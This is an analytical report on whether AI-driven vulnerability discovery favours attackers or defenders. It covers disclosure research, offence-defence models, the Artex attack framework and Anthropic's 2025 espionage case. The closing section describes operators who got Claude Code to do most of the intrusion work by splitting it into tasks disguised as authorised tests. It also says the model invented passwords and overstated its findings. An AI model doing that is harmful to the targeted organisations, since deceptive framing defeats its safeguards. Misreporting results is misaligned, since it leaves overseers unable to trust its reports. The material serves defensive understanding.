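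Online services avoid most of the delay. When a company repairs software that runs on its own computers, every customer gets the repair at once without installing anything. Some of the flaws that Glasswing partners reported were probably in such services, where a head start can help fastest. A head start helps least with unsupported devices such as the hospital scanner. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the internet or replace it, but both cost money. The British government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Such liability could make manufacturers pay more of that cost.

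## Do published findings and tools help attackers more than defenders?

The image library's maintainers publish an advisory so that phone owners will install the update. Attackers read the same advisory and learn that any phone without the update is vulnerable. Most publications about security flaws reach both attackers and defenders, and which group benefits more depends a lot on how much detail the publication includes.

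### From a test score to a complete tool

| What someone publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model's test score | A warning of what attackers may soon do | Help with choosing a model |
| Notice that a flaw exists | Time to prepare for an update | A product worth searching |
| A patch | A repair, once they install it | The location of the flaw in every copy without the patch |
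| A technical account | A way to check whether they are exposed and to recognise attacks | An explanation of the flaw, and a hint about similar ones |
| A working exploit | Proof that the flaw is real, and a test of the repair | The means to attack at once |
| A complete tool | Cheap tests of their own systems | The same tests, run against other people's systems |

A test score does not reveal any vulnerability, but it can still help an attacker choose a model. AISI's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, showed criminals that the model would carry out attacks cheaply and without refusing. Criminals could have learned this by downloading the model and trying it, but most hospitals could not have, so the report probably helped defenders more.

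A technical account can save an attacker much more work. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI agent on 15 publicly known flaws. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 13 of them with the CVE description and only one without it. It could also search the web, so it may have found other people's exploits for some of the flaws. A model that finds flaws by itself depends less on the description, so publishing one helps the strongest attackers less than it did in 2024.

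Maintainers usually know about a flaw before the public does, so a published exploit seldom helps them write the patch. It is more useful to a hospital's technicians, who can use it to check that an update works, and to companies that write attack-detection software. But among attackers, it helps the least skilled most, because they no longer have to build an exploit themselves.

### When knowledge favours the attacker

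Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a general way to judge these cases. They first consider what attackers would know anyway, because publishing something adds little if attackers can discover it themselves or learn it from each other. They then consider whether attackers would understand the publication, and how much more they would need before they could do harm.

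Publication helps some attackers much more than others. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the published knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong teams that had almost reached it themselves. Exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

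Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it to excuse its own publication. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their objection doesn't apply to Linus Torvalds's suggestion that any security bug found by AI is already public, because that suggestion depends on attackers finding the bug themselves, not on someone else publishing it.

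The framework adds three considerations for defenders: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. All three usually favour defenders in software. A maintainer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically.

Disclosure works much less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where people were used to publishing such findings.

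Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making a similar mistake. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, two master's students replicated it to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that delays in software disclosure often lasted only about a month. The developers of Grover, a model built to write fake news, argued that people need to know about an attack to prepare for it. These arguments assume that a defence exists and that people can easily adopt it.

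Attackers often use AI to exploit social habits instead of software flaws. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their models to evade it, and checking every phone call would be expensive and intrusive. Publication may also help defenders less because large technology companies employ many AI researchers, who might have made the same discovery anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

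This argument applies only partly to hacking models. They attack software, so each flaw they find can be patched, and the old case for disclosing individual flaws still mostly holds. The unsupported hospital scanner is more like the locks, because someone has to replace it. A published tool is a harder case than a published flaw, because attackers can use it against any system whose owner is slow to update.

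### Faster patches and more attacks

Economists and security researchers have measured both effects of disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given time. For example, if a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

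An earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), found that attacks fell when a patch came out for a flaw that was already public. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined, which suggests that attackers were already learning from patches twenty years ago.

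Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured a much larger rise. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that were present before anyone disclosed the flaw they exploited. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had known to be zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

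Disclosure did not necessarily make the flaws 100,000 times as harmful. That figure is the largest increase, not a typical one, and many of the later attacks would have hit computers that were already patched. Attackers who knew about a flaw before disclosure also had a reason to use it sparingly, since each use risked revealing it. After disclosure they no longer had that reason, and other attackers began using the flaw too.

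Together, the studies suggest that disclosure changes who gets hurt. Before disclosure, a few attackers use the flaw against chosen victims, who have no patch and usually don't know the flaw exists. Once it is public, many attackers try it on everyone, and the victims are mostly those who have not updated. A journalist targeted by an intelligence service may be much safer after disclosure, while a hospital that has not installed the patch is in more danger.

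### How soon attackers act now

Recent figures on the time between publication and attack seem to contradict each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that figure from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median gap of 272 days. Only 23 per cent were exploited within the first week, and 47 per cent took more than a year.

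Much of the difference probably arises because Heaton appears to date an attack by the day the flaw entered the catalogue, which can be long after the first attack. The catalogue started in November 2021, and many of its early entries were flaws that attackers had been using for years. VulnCheck, which looks for the earliest evidence of an attack, found much shorter gaps. In the first half of 2025, 32.1 per cent of the flaws it added to its own list had been exploited on or before the day their CVE appeared, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. The share is 12.9 per cent by Heaton's method.

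Rapid7's figure may be wrong in the other direction if it is based mainly on new flaws, because slow attacks on those flaws have not happened yet. Attackers can act quickly on new flaws and still keep using old ones, so a company that watches only this week's advisories will miss many of the flaws that criminals use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

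These percentages cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of those published. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic. That share may grow, since many of these CVEs are recent and some attacks go unnoticed, but it suggests that attackers ignore most published flaws. Publication is most dangerous for the few easily exploited flaws in widely used products.

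Owners are slow even with those. Poireault, citing Moody's, reports a median patching time of 87 days. If patching takes that long and attacks begin within a week, a typical system stays unpatched for more than eleven weeks while attackers are using the flaw.

A patch can help people locate a flaw because it is much smaller than the program it repairs. Someone searching the image library for a flaw has 2,000 functions to read, but comparing the versions before and after a patch may show changes in only one or two. If the new version checks the picture size, the old one presumably did not. Vendors of closed products publish only compiled programs, which are harder to compare, but AI models can now help with that too. The consultancy Ankura cites attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint servers in July 2026 as an example of attackers learning quickly from a new patch, although the US government had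 not disclosed the scale of those attacks.

Maintainers cannot avoid this by staying quiet about what a patch does. Attackers can compare the versions anyway, while the hospital's technicians may not realise the update is urgent. Hiding a security fix among many ordinary changes only lengthens the attackers' search, and a model can read hundreds of changes cheaply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

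### Artex and other tools made for testing

In 2026, attackers began using Artex, an agentic framework that could run much of an attack by itself. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had published it on GitHub. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The FBI dates the release to July, and Greig dates it to August.

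Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how the Artex framework works. The user supplies a model, a target and a goal, and has little to do after that. One AI agent divides the goal into tasks, other agents carry them out, and all of them record what they learn in a shared map of the target. The developer intended Artex for tests authorised by a system's owner, but the software could not enforce this.

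According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The notice also reports that attackers gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service sold by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. However, the version reprinted six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, so the true number of break-ins may be much lower.

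*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The FBI stresses that they let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. These views are compatible, because a tool can help many more people do what skilled attackers could already do. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Artex extended the Goldilocks zone to less skilled attackers.

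It is harder to tell what defenders gained. A company can run Artex on its own network and repair what it finds, but companies seldom announce such tests, while investigators write about break-ins, so the public record is bound to make the tool look worse than it is. Defenders did benefit from being able to study the public code and how it behaves. Artex produces a lot of noticeable network activity, and the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists signs that organisations can use to recognise it. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers also found security flaws in Artex itself. These gains may not last, because attackers can disguise the signs and, as the NCSC warns, later frameworks may be built for stealth.

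On 8 October the developer took Artex off GitHub. In a statement left there, which Cox (2026) describes in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, the developer denied any link to the attacks and said that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent." The developer would stop updating the public version and move to a closed one. By then it was too late to recall the code. Cox (2026), in *I'm not going to remove the repository*, found several people still distributing it on GitHub in late November, and the title quotes a refusal to take it down. The FBI adds that attackers can get a commercial version, Artex Pro, so closing the source code does not help much unless the seller also checks its customers.

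In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex control panels on the open internet. Some may have belonged to honest testers, and many may have been installed before 8 October, so the number is not proof that the withdrawal had no effect. The withdrawal presumably slowed improvements to the tool and may have put off some casual users. Cisco Talos thinks the open release and the copies "almost certainly" helped different groups of attackers adopt Artex.

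A second withdrawal followed in November, when ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, removed the free version of a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it. ThreatBook had bought the tool two months earlier. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), other GitHub users had already made over 1,300 copies, and some remain available. ThreatBook warned that the copies might be unsafe. Honest testers are more likely than criminals to heed such a warning, so a late withdrawal may take a tool away from defenders more than from attackers.

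Withdrawing Artex earlier might have worked better. If the developer had pulled it within days, before many people had copied it, attackers would have had to build their own version or choose another tool. One alternative was PentAGI, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of it reachable on the internet. The availability of other tools weakens the case that Artex alone made the difference. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against using this as an excuse, since the developer of each framework could point to all the others.

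Artex has no model of its own, so the companies that supply its models can also block accounts they see using it for attacks. However, the FBI found that attackers mostly used cheap DeepSeek models, which did not noticeably resist requests presented as penetration testing. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal access keys for AI services, then using those keys to pay for more attacks. A provider can cancel a stolen key only after it notices the theft.

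### Publishing part of a finding

Researchers can withhold the part of a finding that would help attackers most. Fang and colleagues published their results on GPT-4 but withheld the prompts, the written instructions they gave the model, after OpenAI asked them to. They offered to share the prompts on request. Withholding the prompts made the study harder to check and probably did not delay attackers for long. The same prompts failed with every other model they tested, so most of the ability came from GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. A skilled attacker could have written new prompts in a few days.

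Delaying the technical details of a flaw works better if attackers cannot easily get them from the patch. For a browser with public code, a 30-day delay may now give almost no protection, which is why Project Zero dropped its own. For a closed industrial device whose updates only customers receive, a delay could still help. But it also hurts defenders. Without the details, the hospital cannot tell whether a setting on its network already blocks the attack, and a security company cannot write a rule to detect it. A finder can reduce this harm by giving the details privately to companies that make detection software, though each additional recipient may leak them.

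A finder can also prove that it already has a report, without revealing its contents, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, as Anthropic did in April for unpatched flaws. The hash is a string computed from the report with a public formula, and nobody can feasibly recover the report from it. Changing even one comma in the report produces a completely different hash, so the finder cannot alter the report later without being detected.

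If a report contains only a predictable sentence, such as one naming a product and a common type of flaw, an attacker could guess it by hashing thousands of likely sentences until one matched the published hash. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the report before computing the hash and revealing the number later.

A hash proves only that a text existed. It does not show that the flaw is real or serious, or that the finder has told the maintainers, and it gives owners nothing to act on. So it is mainly useful for holding a company to its claims. A company that says it has found thousands of flaws can publish a hash for each one at almost no risk. Outsiders can then count how many reports the company eventually reveals, check how many of those describe real flaws, and ask about the rest.

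## Does growing capability favour attack or defence?

Attackers and defenders will both get better models eventually, and a restriction mainly changes who gets them first. Its value therefore depends partly on what happens once both sides have them. If better models on both sides favour defence, a restriction only has to last until defenders gain that advantage. If they favour attack, people will be in more danger when the restriction ends.

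### What the balance depends on

Political scientists first applied the idea of an offence-defence balance to armies. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that no single ratio can describe hacking. She subtracts what each side spends on an operation from what it gains, compares the results, and finds that the balance differs from one contest to another.

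Slayton argues that attackers seem to dominate mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders are badly managed. She accepts that complexity helps attackers. If both sides hunt for flaws scattered at random through a huge system, defenders are unlikely to find every flaw before an attacker finds one. But defenders have full access to their own system, and can check for common mistakes before release and keep scanning and updating afterwards.

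Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. People seldom write such knowledge down, so the attackers needed spies as well as hackers. She estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. However, both sides valued the programme far above these costs, so expense alone may not deter a determined state.

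By this reasoning, a better hacking model helps a criminal who wants to copy a hospital's records more than it helps a saboteur who wants to damage a particular machine. But Slayton's cost estimates may no longer hold, because skilled labour was the largest cost for both sides in 2017 and models now do some of that work.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that "balance" can also refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions, for instance if attacks become more common but less damaging. Lohn thinks asking which side is ahead is not very useful, since the goal is to help defence either way. War on the Rocks similarly recommends looking for especially vulnerable targets instead of reaching one verdict. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs to know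 how stronger models on both sides would change the danger to those targets.

### How investment can help attackers first and defenders later

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. It uses the example of a border wall. An invader can walk around a wall that covers half the border, but not one that covers all of it, so the second half of the wall adds much more protection than the first.

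Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the search for software flaws follows a similar pattern, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so defenders don't know about most of the flaws attackers have found. At first, more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws that defenders don't know about. But the number of flaws is finite, and defenders who keep improving eventually find almost all of them, which leaves attackers with very few.

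In their formula, a system has N flaws, the attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero-days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The average number of zero-days the attacker holds is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender misses. If there are ten flaws and both sides make equal effort, the attacker holds an average of 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten.

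Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as allowing the two sides' discoveries to be related. They also treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which is true only if the defender repairs it.

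In some contests, growing capability on both sides never shifts the advantage to defence. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 out of ten missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, five out of twenty get through. The defender could prevent this increase only by filling the air with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is practical. Software resembles the missile example if defenders fail to repair many of the flaws they find.

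### An illustration with 100 flaws

A simple model can show how much repair matters. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real system. Suppose there are N flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find. Attackers then know of Nx(1 − rx) flaws that nobody has repaired. With 100 flaws, the results are:

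| Share each side finds (x) | Unrepaired flaws known to attackers if defenders repair all they find (r = 1) | If defenders repair half of what they find (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

When x and r are both 0.5, attackers know of 50 flaws. Defenders have also found 25 of those and repaired 12.5, which leaves 37.5 unrepaired.

If defenders repair every flaw they find, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, and then falls. More generally, if defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find, the danger peaks when each side finds a share x = 1/(2r) of all flaws. If defenders repair 80 per cent, the peak is at 62.5 per cent. If they repair only half, the danger rises until each side finds every flaw, so it never falls. If they repaired only one in eight, the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that maintainers had patched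 by November 2026, attackers would know of about 80 unrepaired flaws when each side finds 90 per cent.

Even a few remaining flaws can be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one. If each side has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 flaws, and defenders repair all they find, attackers are left with about one usable flaw on average and a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. Organisations use several layers of protection so that one flaw is not enough for an attacker. According to CSET, Lohn has argued that large-scale attackers who adapt as they go are breaking down this defence too.

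One side may also search more thoroughly than the other. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computing to run. Defenders might then be unable to afford to check everything they own, while attackers could concentrate on one part. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If attackers find 50 and defenders find and repair 20, attackers are left with 40 on average. If attackers find 20 and defenders repair 50, attackers are left with 10.

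### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The illustration assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance. If defenders tend to find the same flaws as attackers, their repairs are much more useful. Suppose each side finds half the flaws, and defenders know 80 per cent of the flaws attackers find. Attackers are then left with 10 unrepaired flaws instead of 25 if defenders repair everything they find, and 30 instead of 37.5 if defenders repair only half of what they find.

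Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. Two or more parties had independently reported the same flaw in 12.7 per cent of cases, with rates from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. The researchers first published higher rates for the two browsers, but corrected them after discovering that Chrome's records counted automatic reports, and repeated reports by one person, as duplicates.

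In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws the exploits used. CyberScoop reports that this share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years. On average, an exploit remained useful for 6.9 years after its discovery.

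RAND's figures probably understate rediscovery. The researchers compared one private collection with public records, so they missed any flaws that another government or criminal group had found and kept secret. Ablon said that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws that people chose to report, which may differ from those that attackers keep secret.

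The studies still allow a rough estimate of where people stood on the curve. If discoveries are independent, the chance that others have also found a given flaw equals the share of all flaws they have found. Rates of 5.7 to 12.7 per cent would then mean that x was about 0.06 to 0.13, where more searching by both sides helps attackers. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which raises the overlap, so the true share may have been lower. This supports an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, that defensive searching did little to reduce attackers' supply of flaws because defenders were unlikely to find the particular ones attackers knew.

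AI has probably increased the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and Linux developers have since seen this happen with AI. However, researchers often use the same few models, whereas an attacker may train a different one or search old products that no defender is checking.

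### Whether flaws run out

If software contains a limited number of flaws, repairing them should eventually make it safer. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this on the OpenBSD operating system in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Over the seven and a half years they studied, people reported fewer flaws in the oldest code as time went on. The improvement was slow, because the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years. Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Reports can therefore drop because familiar ways of searching have stopped finding flaws, even though some remain.

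Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, distinguish how fast a search finds flaws from how long it keeps finding them. They model discoveries per week as C × t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks, C is the initial pace, and α determines how quickly that pace falls. If α is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit. If α is below 1, the formula lets the total grow indefinitely, although any real program must have a finite number of flaws.

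Earlier studies put α at 2 to 4 for basic fuzzing and at about 0.4 for groups of people whom companies pay to report flaws. In a technical companion paper, Lohn and Jackson estimate initial rates of 85.5 flaws a week for fuzzing and 6 for people. With those figures and an α of 3, fuzzing finds about 43 flaws in total, nearly all within ten weeks. The people find about 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years, and they are still finding one every two weeks at the end of that time. The totals are not directly comparable because the data came from different programs, but people clearly keep finding flaws for longer.

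Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools help defence because a developer can use them to find flaws before releasing a product. They worry more about "creative" tools, which keep finding new flaws long after release. These could give attackers a steady supply of flaws to exploit and leave defenders making endless repairs.

This danger depends on who has the tool. A flaw exists whether or not a defender finds it, so a creative tool that only defenders use does little harm unless attackers learn about flaws from patches that owners haven't yet installed. If attackers have the tool too, they can exploit the flaws they find while defenders are still fixing them. Lohn and Jackson's argument is therefore a better reason to restrict such tools at first than to avoid building them.

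Their distinction also suggests a way to investigate Alex Stamos's question of whether the pool of flaws is finite. A developer could run one model repeatedly on unchanged software, record how quickly its discoveries decline, and then repeat the test with the next model. If the new model found many serious flaws that the old one had missed, the pool would be far from empty.

### Whether new code replaces the flaws that defenders repair

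Software also changes during the search for flaws. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. They quote Lohn's forecast that AI will probably produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend."

New flaws matter most over several rounds of repair. Suppose defenders find 90 per cent of the flaws in each round and repair half of those. Even at that rate, 100 initial flaws fall to 55 after one round, about 30 after two and 17 after three. But if developers add 20 new flaws in each round, the total settles at about 44. If they add 45, it stays at 100.

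AI could increase the number of new flaws simply by helping people write more software. The tests that found security risks in roughly 44 per cent of AI coding tasks don't show how many such flaws reach users or whether human programmers would have done better. AI can also help developers find mistakes before release. Google used it to find a flaw in the SQLite database software that human reviewers had missed, and developers fixed it before it appeared in any release, so users didn't need to install a patch.

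### Why equal progress can still help attackers

Lohn and Jackson also examine the race between exploits and patches. In the data they used, about 80 per cent of flaws had a patch on the day of disclosure, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. But after 100 days, only about half of all machines had the patch for a typical flaw.

They then calculated the share of systems that attackers could exploit when a flaw became public before its patch was ready. It peaked at 41 per cent after 55 days and was still 8.5 per cent after a year. They also calculated how this would change if technology sped up different parts of the race:

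| Change | Effect on the share of exploitable systems |
|---|---|
| Developers write patches instantly | Peak about 13 per cent lower |
| Owners install patches five times as fast | Peak about 25 per cent lower |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | About 60 per cent higher after 100 days |
| Both sides write instantly | About 30 per cent higher after 100 days |

If patches and exploits both appear instantly, attackers gain because system owners still take months to install the patches. Lohn and Jackson therefore recommend investing in faster installation before investing in faster patch writing. For example, better ways to test a patch could reassure a hospital that an update won't stop its equipment from working.

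The exact percentages are uncertain because much of the data came from studies published in 2017 or earlier. The instant-exploit results also assume that attackers exploit every new flaw, although in practice they ignore most. But instant exploits, which were hypothetical in 2022, are now close to Project Zero's working assumption.

Lohn and Jackson apply similar reasoning to phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent emails to trick people into letting them in. Each extra message makes it more likely that somebody will click, but also that somebody will report the campaign. If 3 per cent of recipients click, an attacker does best with 26 messages and has a 28 per cent chance of getting in undetected. If AI writes messages so convincing that 30 per cent click, and fewer people report them, the chance rises to 84 per cent with only nine messages. If detection software also improves, from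 catching 1 per cent of messages to 25 per cent, the chance falls back to 28 per cent.

A criminal could write nine careful emails without AI, so companies that criminals already target might not receive many more of them. The danger is greater for organisations that were not previously worth the effort.

### Organisations that adopt defences late

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for such organisations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, and 19 per cent had trained staff in security during the past year.

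Many of these organisations have avoided serious attacks because people with the skills to attack them were scarce, could often earn a good living legally and risked arrest if they turned to crime. Suppose an attack on a small hospital costs $5,000 in skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average, so no profit-seeking criminal would attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the hospital's security is no worse. AI can also hide the habits and reused code that help investigators identify attackers, so more people may take the risk.

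An attacker's profit is also a poor guide to the damage an attack causes. The WannaCry ransomware brought in about $250,000 in ransom but caused more than $4 billion in losses.

Large companies can also be slow to patch. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software that it used to build websites. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither. A model that was better at finding flaws would have made little difference, because Equifax already knew about this one.

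Murphy and Stone argue that the eventual turn towards defence applies only to organisations that respond to danger by investing. In the illustration, r can stand for the share of known flaws that one organisation has repaired on its own machines. A well-run company might have an r of 0.95 and a hospital an r of 0.3, with both using software that has the same 100 flaws. As better models raise x from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of unrepaired flaws known to attackers falls from about 26 to 13 at the company but rises from about 43 to 66 at the hospital. The same progress in AI can therefore favour defence at one organisation and attack at another, which supports Slayton's view that there is no single balance between attack and defence.

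Trailing-edge organisations may eventually spend more on security, but Murphy and Stone expect most to do so only after suffering substantial damage.

### What each policy assumes about the short and long run

Forecasts differ partly because they cover different periods and kinds of attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* reported in 2025 that experts expected AI to keep favouring attackers, though by a gradually shrinking margin. An article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that defence probably has more to gain from automation, but it covers state operations, not ordinary crime. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching for flaws could favour either side in the short run. In the long run, they expect it to favour defence decisively if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

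| Policy | Assumption about the short run | Assumption about the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to a few defenders first | Attackers would gain more than defenders from an immediate release | Repairs made during the head start will still protect people when it ends |
| Give vetted users more access | Many defenders can use the model while few attackers get in | Access can widen as repairs catch up |
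| Release hosted models widely | Defenders will adopt the model faster than attackers, or attackers already succeed so often that it adds little | Wider use will bring the turn towards defence sooner |
| Publish the weights | The benefits to defenders outweigh misuse that nobody can monitor | Defence will remain strong enough that nobody needs to withdraw the model |
| Let a government control release | Officials can recognise a dangerous model and delay it | Officials can tell when the danger has passed and will then lift the controls |

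A restriction works by keeping the share of flaws that attackers find below the share that defenders find. In the illustration, suppose defenders find 50 flaws and repair them all, while attackers without the new model find 10, of which five remain unrepaired. When attackers get an equal model and find 50, they are left with 25 unrepaired flaws. If defenders had repaired nothing, attackers would have all 50. The restriction limited what attackers could find for a while and gave defenders time to make repairs, but only the repairs still protect people after it ends.

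This question matters most when models can no longer improve much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a leading developer then has little or no advantage over those who catch up, so safety depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. Defenders who had needed a head start with each new model would no longer get one.

Supporters of wide release could accept this analysis and still want to move quickly. They may think a long restriction delays the repairs that would bring the turn towards defence. They may also agree with Saxe that skilled attackers gain little from a better model. For the well-run company in the illustration, reaching the turn sooner could be worth a brief increase in danger. But the hospital repairs less than half of its known flaws, so stronger models on both sides would only increase the danger to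 it until it repaired or replaced more of its systems.

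## How attackers and defenders have responded to AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first publicly known case of AI doing most of the work in an attack, in which a spying group used Claude against about 30 organisations. Since then, many attackers have moved to tools and models that no single company can switch off, so defenders depend more on protecting and monitoring their own systems.

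### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's report, attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and presented them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as authorised security tests.

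Claude examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Only a few attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

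Anthropic could see this because the model ran on its own service. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. The company closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations, informed the authorities and improved its software for detecting such activity.

Security researchers complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The company had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, file names and other traces that let an organisation search for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the omission and thought existing detection software would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic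 also didn't show how it had measured the model's share of the work, and had to correct an early statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second.

Anthropic's main claim became easier to believe in 2026, when other companies and several governments saw AI agents do similar work. Those cases do not confirm its figure of 80 to 90 per cent or its attribution to China.

### Official warnings before the rise

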